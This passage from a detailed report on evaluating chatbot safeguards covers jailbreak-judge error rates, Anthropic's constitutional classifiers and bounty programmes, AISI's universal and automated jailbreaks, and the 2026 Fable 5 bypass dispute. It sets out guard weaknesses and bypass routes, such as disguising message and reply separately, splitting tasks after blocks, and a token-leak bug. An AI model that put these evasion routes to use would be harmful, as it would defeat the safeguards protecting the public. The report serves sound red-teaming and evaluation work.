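The evaluators' success rates for that attack on a single chat model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. These are the results for five of the eight, with both chat models combined:

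| Evaluator | Real successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted as successes | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 9 | 8 | 47 |

A total can look reasonable even when most of the judgements behind it are wrong. OpenAI's service reported 58 successes, closer to the true total of 48 than Llama Guard's 65, but only 13 of the 58 were real. Many of the other 45 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, because the service scored the reply without seeing the request. A developer reading the 58 replies to find out what went wrong would mostly find refusals.

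The evaluators also disagreed about which chat model was easier to attack. Hand labeling gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look easier to attack, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI's service made Llama 3 look easier, at 7.7% against 3.5%. Large differences were more reliable, and all eight evaluators agreed that the second attack succeeded far more often than the first.

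Some of the disagreement is about what should count as a successful attack. A search for refusal phrases treats any reply without one as a success, including an obvious joke. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes when it uses two labels, whereas *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete answer. The cutoff on a rating scale also affects the success rate. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% by counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% by counting only 5s.

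The hand labels are also open to dispute. They come from one person, who wrote the criteria after a trial run and could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues offer them as a reference point rather than as the truth.

### Correcting the count

An evaluator has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, just as a guard does. If $s$ is the true success rate of the attacks, $m$ is the share of real successes the evaluator misses and $f$ is the share of failures it counts as successes, then

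$$\text{reported rate} = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its automatic evaluator missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes, based on 400 replies labelled by people. An evaluator with these error rates would report a success rate of about 39% if the true rate were 50%, and about 3% if the true rate were 1%. The two errors cancel when the true rate is about 9%.

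The same evaluator can therefore make a weak system look stronger, and a strong system weaker, than it is. False successes are the bigger worry for a well-guarded chatbot, where few attacks succeed, so a red team should read every reported success before claiming to have broken the chatbot. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring.

Error rates from an earlier paper can't reliably correct the count, because an evaluator's rates vary too much from one set of replies to another. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four evaluators with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. On Wan and colleagues' replies, the same classifier found only 27 of the 48 successes, or 56%. The most likely reason is that Gao's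 replies came from a set built to validate that classifier, while many of the successes it missed in the other study were fake news and fake reviews.

The other three evaluators in Gao's comparison were small chat models prompted to act as judges. They found 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful replies, although he had not tuned the prompt and a better one might have helped. *JailMeter* reports the opposite error in one published evaluator. It found 98.63% of the successes, but only 29.09% of the replies it counted as successes were real ones, so it would have reported more than three times as many successes as there were.

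Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the evaluator's precision. This removes the false successes but, as he acknowledges, does not account for the missed ones. To correct for both, a red team also has to divide by the share of real successes that the evaluator finds. It should estimate both figures by labelling a sample of its own results.

The sample has to include attacks that the evaluator recorded as failures. Liu and colleagues manually reviewed only the attacks recorded as successes, so their review could lower the success count but not raise it. *AI Security Leaderboard* based its error rates on 400 replies, balanced between recorded successes and recorded failures, and found that the evaluator had missed nearly a quarter of the real successes, and a third of those in biology.

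## How much expert effort it takes to break a guarded system

Few attacks get through a well-guarded chatbot, and the percentage that do depends heavily on which attacks the red team tried. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper of January 2025, for example, an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of a set of attacks that Anthropic had generated automatically. A version of the same model gave harmful answers to only about 14% of a sample of messages from human red-teamers.

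The subjects, the scoring and the attacks all differed. Anthropic had thrown out any generated prompt that failed even against a model with no safety training, but it suspects that the red-teamers often changed a question so much that the answer no longer counted as harmful.

A determined attacker keeps trying until something works and then reuses it, so the success rate of the average attempt doesn't matter to him. Expert programmes therefore often measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. A student who found one for the homework tutor could use it to get every essay he needed for the rest of the year and could share it with his friends.

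### Why the target is a universal jailbreak

Anthropic worries most that a chatbot could help someone without scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person would need detailed help with many separate steps, and the answers would have to be reliable because he couldn't check them himself. A trick that works on one question in five would therefore be of little use to him.

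The paper includes a simple model of this. If a project has $N$ steps and the attacker has the same independent chance $q$ of getting a full answer at each, his chance of getting all of them is

$$q^N$$

Anthropic sets $q$ at 0.6, based on its most successful red-teamer. The chance of success is then about 1 in 165 with ten steps and 1 in 27,000 with twenty. Anthropic's own version also allows for partial answers. Real steps are not equally hard, and an attacker who gets nine answers may find the tenth in a library. Anthropic offers the model only as an illustration, but the calculation shows why a method that works on nearly every question is much more dangerous than one that works on half.

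The argument is weaker when a single answer is enough to cause harm. A student who wants one essay written needs to get past a tutoring chatbot's guard only once, and a single reply can leak a customer's address. Getting one such answer may be much easier than the time needed to find a universal jailbreak suggests.

A count of hours also doesn't reflect the tester's experience or use of automation. An expert who has attacked similar guards for two years starts with that experience, and a program can send thousands of messages unattended. The figure usually excludes the time other people spent discovering techniques that the tester looked up.

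### From a list of rules to a trained guard

The guards in Anthropic's study are language models that the company trained on artificial examples. Anthropic starts with a list of rules in ordinary language, which it calls a constitution. The rules describe what the guard should block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and what it should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A constitution for the tutor might block complete essays and allow outlines and comments on drafts.

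A language model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful, but not to refuse harmful requests, then writes requests in every category and replies to them. Another model filters out refusals. For variety, software translates and rewords the examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red team generates further attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless messages collected from contractors to reduce false alarms. It then trains the guards on the whole collection.

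Unlike Llama Guard's method, this one does not require anyone to label thousands of texts by hand. If students found a new way to get essays out of the tutor, the developer could add to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the guard. This is slower than giving gpt-oss-safeguard a new policy, but the retrained guard does not have to read a policy every time it runs.

The original system had one guard for messages and another for replies. The reply guard gives a score after every token, predicting whether the complete reply will be harmful. Training gradually changes how it calculates this score:

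$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the raw score after token $t$, $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the guard uses each token's score on its own, which makes learning stable. By the end, it uses the highest score so far. This matches how the guard works in practice, because it can't resume a reply once it has stopped it.

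### The prototype and its 183 testers

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and some newcomers. It counts 183 of them as active, meaning only that they sent at least 15 messages and the guards blocked them at least three times.

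The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about the four kinds of weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. A language model checked this against a list of expected points. Anthropic told the participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed, and they could then try once more.

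None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five, and the best participant got six across all of their reports. The prototype therefore leaked harmful information, though nobody found a single method that worked on all ten questions.

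Because a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten questions, the result depended heavily on the hardest one. Only four reports included an acceptable answer to that question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest. The same attacks might have come much closer to a universal jailbreak with an easier set of questions. But Anthropic believes the best reports owed much of their success to weaknesses in the grading, which could reward long answers full of technical but less useful material.

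One report at first appeared to answer everything. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the reply guard had flagged the text, so it did not count the report. Leaving it out is reasonable in a test of the guard, but an attacker could still have used the error. Anthropic also concludes that red teams need to test the software around the guard.

Anthropic estimated the figure of more than 3,000 hours by counting the periods in which each participant used the system, then adjusting the total using a survey of how long people said they had worked. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic warns that self-reported hours may make the estimate too high. The mean is about 26 hours per active participant, though some surely worked far more than others.

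The prototype's worst fault was refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Like the judge in the GPT-Eliezer thread, it blocked many attacks partly because it blocked so many messages of any kind. Its success against 183 people therefore doesn't show that a usable guard would do as well.

### A usable version and a public test

Anthropic then trained smaller guards that covered only chemical weapons, using a much longer list of permitted content. According to Anthropic's announcement, the guards cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

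According to the paper, the attacks in this fixed test used techniques absent from the guards' training, which makes the result more convincing. But Anthropic chose the guards' thresholds to catch as many of its own generated attacks as possible, within limits on false alarms, so the 4.4% figure may make the guards look slightly better than they are. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so chemistry students would have been affected more than the average user.

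In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of this system online for a week and let people try to break it with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Since 339 is also the number of users who passed the first question, the participant count may leave out people who tried and failed it.

For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants then did so on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close, but had needed to supply parts of an answer and adjust the method for some questions. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total. (When Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty had turned up one universal jailbreak, it seems to have meant this demonstration, since the 183 earlier testers found none.)

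Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions in the answer. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, when it would normally watch for users who kept setting them off and fix any weakness it found. But the participants had only seven days, and the prizes were small compared with what a government or criminal group could spend.

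### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that each of the 183 testers had the same chance $p$ of finding a universal jailbreak and that their results were independent. The chance that all of them would fail is $(1-p)^{183}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that brings this down to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/183} \approx 0.016$$

If each tester's chance of success were higher than about 1.6%, no tester would succeed in fewer than one in twenty programmes like this. When there are no successes, dividing 3 by the number of testers gives nearly the same limit.

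Many people may attack a popular chatbot, so even a 1.6% chance of success per person matters. If 339 people each had an independent 1.6% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is 99.6%. So although no one succeeded in the bounty, a somewhat larger group could still have been almost certain to break the system.

In the public demonstration, one of 339 entries (about 0.3%) produced a universal jailbreak. The guards and questions were different, so this isn't an estimate of $p$ for the prototype. But if $p$ had been 0.3%, there would have been a 58% chance that none of the 183 testers found a universal jailbreak. So when a group of that size finds none, that is weak evidence that the system has none.

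The calculation also assumes that a newcomer and a professional are equally likely to succeed. If one of the 183 testers had a 90% chance and the other 182 had none, the programme would still have found nothing one time in ten. The average chance would be only 0.5%, well within the bound, but anyone who hired that one tester would probably get a universal jailbreak. The bound applies only to the average chance of success, but developers have more reason to worry about the best tester, who may not have applied to the programme.

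Testers also don't work independently. Many start from the same published techniques, and some of Anthropic's participants used other language models to help them write attacks. If the guard resists a popular technique, all the testers who rely on that technique fail together. Yang converted guards that failed together into an equivalent number of independent guards, and the same idea applies to testers. If the 183 testers were equivalent to 20 independent ones, the upper bound would be about 14% instead of 1.6%. Nobody knows the right number, and it would be different for each programme.

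Counting hours instead of people does not solve this. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the rate is about one per 1,000 hours, but only if every hour is equally productive. An expert's tenth hour, when he has begun to understand the guard, is surely worth more than the first hours of ten newcomers.

### Judging the message and the reply together

Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), bears this out. It reports further red-teaming of the older design, which used one guard for messages and another for replies. Anthropic calls a break "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight target questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such breaks. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours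 on each.

The prototype of the older design had earlier withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but it refused about 44% of real traffic. This version refused only 0.073% and protected a newer main model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer who could use only the less strict version would have had to expect breaks, even though its guards were not necessarily worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

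The main weakness was that each guard checked only half the exchange. Attackers could make the message look harmless to the first guard and the reply look harmless to the second, although anyone who read both would see the problem. The tutor has a milder version of this weakness when its output guard can't distinguish an essay from a student's corrected draft.

Disguising an exchange in this way can make the main model less competent. Anthropic tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Because the two results differed so much, Anthropic expected that someone would find other attacks that reduced accuracy less.

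A single guard, called an exchange classifier, replaced the two guards. It reads the message first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the main model generates it, with the message still in view. The old message guard could serve as the exchange classifier without special training, but running it on replies too increased the guards' computation by 50%.

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller guard in front of the larger one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. In the final system, a probe on the main model's activations screens traffic first and passes on about 5.5%. The system then judges those exchanges by combining the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger guard. This system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone and adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model.

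### Training a probe to wait for the evidence

A probe that checks text as it appears is hard to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations with the tutor open with the same paragraph about Sarajevo. One continues into a full essay, which the policy forbids, and the other stops after a short explanation. An ordinary training method would push the probe towards a score of 50% during the shared paragraph, even though that paragraph breaks no rule, because half the examples that contain it are labelled harmful.

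Anthropic's solution is to give the probe's errors different weights at different points in the text:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar{z}_k/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Low scores get weights close to zero, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless with little penalty and learn to react when the essay takes shape. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms. Averaging over 16 tokens stops a single odd word from triggering a block.

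On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger guard, although it takes almost no compute to run. But it was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests, which is one reason to have another guard check what it flags.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic ran a red-team programme on each stage of this work:

| System | Messages from red-teamers | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million messages | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the guards |
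|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two guards in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The one high-risk break took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

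The cost savings are clear, but the security comparisons are based on very few breaks. At the separate guards' rate, 198,000 messages would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk breaks. Even if messages were independent, there would be a chance of about 12% of seeing one or none. The final system is probably harder to break than the separate guards, but one break against five is too little evidence to conclude that it improves on the version before it.

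The programmes also differed from each other. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It had also changed the main model. The extra help and money should have led to more breaks, so they may hide some of the improvement.

The third system is the best example of how a clean result can miss weaknesses. Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 messages without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic says in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. An upper bound calculated from the bounty alone would have been correct for its participants but misleading about how well the system resists other attackers.

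The refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 in every million requests, comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the final system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic but its verdicts didn't affect users. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the rate on harmless queries and compares it with the earlier 0.38%, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries the system would refuse. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get weapons advice, so the figure is not quite a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate can hardly be much higher, though, since nearly all traffic is harmless. The separate guards in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement on 0.38% came before the new design.

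### What AISI's experts found

A small team of specialists gets very different results from a bounty programme. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

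AISI also compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

AISI's seven hours cannot be compared directly with the 1,000 or so that the bounty's clean result might suggest. Anthropic added up the time of 183 people, most of whom may have had little chance of success, while AISI timed people who break safeguards for a living. AISI also does not name the two systems it tested, so its times may not apply to Anthropic's guards.

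The 40-fold rise is partly because the earlier attack used a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new method. The 10 minutes cover finding and applying the public weakness, but not the time its discoverer had spent. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the company fixed the weakness. A long time to the first jailbreak therefore protects a system much better when the developer can quickly detect the jailbreak and fix the weakness behind it.

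The figure also doesn't establish a general trend. AISI itself says that progress is uneven and that some very recent systems still fall to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The UK government, however, announced the figure as an increase "from minutes to several hours between model generations", which suggests that new models are usually much harder to break. The time also depends on the subject of the request, and Davies gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that protects only the most dangerous subjects can therefore truthfully report a long time for those, even if its system barely resists other requests.

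Open models are even harder to protect, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the guard. A more capable main model doesn't help much either. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks on them succeeded, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success. AISI says capability could even make things worse if a strong main model understands a language that its weaker guard does not. It attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences.

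### Automated attacks and the newest models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input guard for GPT-5.

This effort is hard to measure in hours, as a bounty programme would. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Once the program exists, running it takes much less human effort. AISI also used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary user who set off a guard so often would probably lose access. AISI therefore advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a guard that checks one exchange at a time can't detect that the same person has failed thousands of times. AISI told both companies about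 the method before publishing it, and both have developed defences against it.

*Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of the earlier model's. OpenAI credits new training of the main model, so the improvement is little evidence about the guards around it. A refusal rate also doesn't show how many hours an expert would need to break the system, since a model could refuse nearly every attack in a collection and still fall to a new one within an afternoon.

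OpenAI adds in its system card that it checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. In its safety overview, it reports that Astra also responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests from human red-teamers.

Astra can also refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged a user as high-risk. A red team with a trusted account may therefore face a more permissive system than a flagged attacker would, and the hours it reports would then be fewer than that attacker would need.

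## How serious a given bypass is

A student who gets past the homework tutor's guard may get a finished essay, or only a paragraph the tutor could safely have shown him anyway. A red team that reports only how many bypasses it found, or how long they took, leaves out what the attacker gained. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was, and Anthropic's newest public model went offline for almost three weeks.

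### Three grades of bypass

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak reaches only material that the guard blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Suppose the tutor's guard blocks sample paragraphs as well as essays, because a student could assemble an essay from them. A student who gets one sample paragraph has found a minor jailbreak. If he gets a complete essay on the First World War, but his method fails on every other subject, the jailbreak is narrow and harmful. If the method works for any essay he is assigned, the jailbreak is universal.

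After a jailbreak succeeds once, someone has to try it on other subjects to tell whether it is narrow or universal. A student who has tried his method only on the First World War doesn't know whether it would also work on photosynthesis, and neither does the developer who reads his report.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its guards to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure of a guard should release only harmless material. It calls these requests the safety margin.

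Suppose the tutor's guard scores a sample paragraph at 0.45 and a finished essay at 0.8, and a student finds a disguise that lowers either score by 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) With a threshold of 0.7, the disguised essay passes at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.3, the disguised paragraph passes at 0.25, but the disguised essay is still far above the threshold. As usual with a lower threshold, the guard also blocks more honest users, in this case students who want to see a sample paragraph.

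The margin helps only against small failures. A disguise that lowered the essay's score from 0.8 to 0.1 would get past either threshold. A wide margin also gives red teams more bypasses to find. A student who gets a sample paragraph from the stricter tutor has bypassed its guard, while the laxer tutor would have given him one anyway. A guard with more reported bypasses may therefore be the safer of the two.

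Margins are especially useful in cybersecurity, where the same request can come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. In a later post on Claude Fable 5, the model in the June dispute, Anthropic divides these requests into four categories. The guards should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic prefers to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. The guards should allow benign uses, such as debugging, but they sometimes block those too.

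Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer when they did. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the guards triggered too easily but defended the choice. He argues that without them Anthropic would not have released Fable at all, so users would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. That argument is weaker for people who work in security, since the guards may send most of their requests to Opus anyway.

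### The tests before launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Fable's guards were therefore meant to block public access to much stronger hacking abilities than Opus 4.8 has. In one Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

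In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) describes guards much like its Constitutional Classifiers. Most of the testers tried to get the system to complete realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The system card reports these results:

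| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bounty with the company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar guards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
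| Private bounty with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red team | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar guards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, about five on another | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
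| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar guards | Not specified | Completed no task, but found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |

AISI's findings are available in its own words, but the others' are public only in Anthropic's summary. Anthropic itself lists several weaknesses of the bounties. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, and identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable. The largest programme tested Opus 4.8, whose probe was not identical to Fable's. The unnamed partner's result is reassuring only about old attacks.

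The automated red team's 5% is more informative because the red team could respond to a block by splitting the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under their default safeguards, so Fable's were clearly stricter. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, but it doesn't say which tasks made up the 5%.

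The guards could also be slow to flag attacks. In a separate test of exploit-writing, where nobody was trying to evade them, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. A guard monitoring a long task may need several steps to detect an attack, much as the tutor's guard needs several sentences to detect an essay.

AISI made the most progress against Fable itself. Its jailbreak worked in several areas of hacking, including finding and exploiting flaws, but mostly on single questions. The three grades don't fit this jailbreak well, because it covered many subjects but didn't reliably complete any long task. AISI warned that its figures came from a compressed test with newly adapted methods and did not measure how Fable compared with other models. When Anthropic released the model, AISI was still modifying the attack and thought the changes might make it succeed on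 long tasks.

### From the launch to the suspension

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, dates the warning to June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem after the administration asked for feedback. Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem.

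That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes the ground in its headline from Lutnick's letter, which named China and Russia among the countries of concern. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible if the letter named a danger without explaining what about the models had created it.

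The other public grounds come mostly from officials speaking to the press. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's claim that the jailbreak could give Fable "Mythos-level capabilities". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, citing Axios, adds the complaint that Anthropic released Fable before the government had set up a planned clearinghouse for new models. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by iTnews, that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

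Some of these complaints are about trust and procedure, and would still apply even if the bypass was minor. Only the claim about Mythos-level capabilities concerns how serious the bypass was.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, says that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On June 30 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

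These test results are Anthropic's own claims, with some outside support from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report. The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions* relays her comment to The Atlantic that the behaviour looked like ordinary defensive work and not a severe jailbreak. More than 100 security experts and executives, including Moussouris, also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. But defenders who want to use the model stand to gain from that argument, and Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

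Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentions only the discovery of flaws, while its June 30 post also reports the exploit code. Anthropic counts the episode as a minor jailbreak, inside the safety margin. But the list of categories it published afterwards puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which the guards should block in its own right. A simple demonstration may not deserve that label, especially if Haiku can write it. Still, Anthropic's judgment that the bypass was minor depends on its own classification of that code.

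Anthropic stated that every jailbreak of Fable reported by June 30 was minor. By then, AISI had gotten Fable itself to answer offensive questions and carry out some steps of malicious work. That output may all have been harmless in practice, but AISI's published findings don't show that it was.

There is a reasonable argument for the government's concern. If weaker models can produce the same output, that output was not dangerous, but the method might still produce output that is. Fable is Mythos with guards around it, so a method that gets past the guards on an easy task might, with more work, reach abilities that no other public model has. AISI's jailbreak had grown in much this way, from single questions to multi-step work in about two days. An official who received Amazon's report on a Thursday could not have known by Friday what else the method could be made to do.

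A direct test would use the method on tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models mostly can't, such as writing the Firefox exploits. If Fable's success rate stayed near Opus 4.8's 8.8%, the method would have exposed little that was new. If it rose towards 88%, the government would have been right. Anthropic says the method exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its post does not describe a test like this.

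Even if the bypass was serious, restricting foreigners' access was a strange remedy, because an American attacker could have used the same method. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, calls export controls a blunt tool. Governments designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, but these models stay in the United States and people abroad use them over the internet.

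Critics also objected to any demand for a guard that nobody can bypass. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thezvi thought that blocking the one reported method would probably be easy, that blocking all jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that outsiders didn't know which the government wanted. The Decoder made a similar criticism, but added that Amodei himself had warned in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of life or death.

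### The new guard and the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new guard against the reported method. On June 26, the Commerce Department let a list of companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

Anthropic says the new guard blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too limited to help an attacker. The guard also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms and doesn't say how many attempts the 99% is based on. The 99% figure covers only the method Amazon reported. Kanwat's retrained guard also did well on a fixed set of attacks but then failed against an adaptive search, so a high score against a known method is weak evidence that a guard will block a new one.

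The fix is also odd if Anthropic's account is right. When the new guard blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws, so the user may get much the same answer. The new guard protects people only if the method could also have drawn something worse from Fable, and Anthropic says it did not. Otherwise, the guard's main effect was probably to satisfy the government, while programmers had to deal with false alarms.

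Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would be important evidence because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Its praise for the old safeguards would also support Anthropic's view that little had been wrong. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. In his own post, as Gold quotes it, Lutnick says that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, but he doesn't assess its guards.

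### A scale for severity

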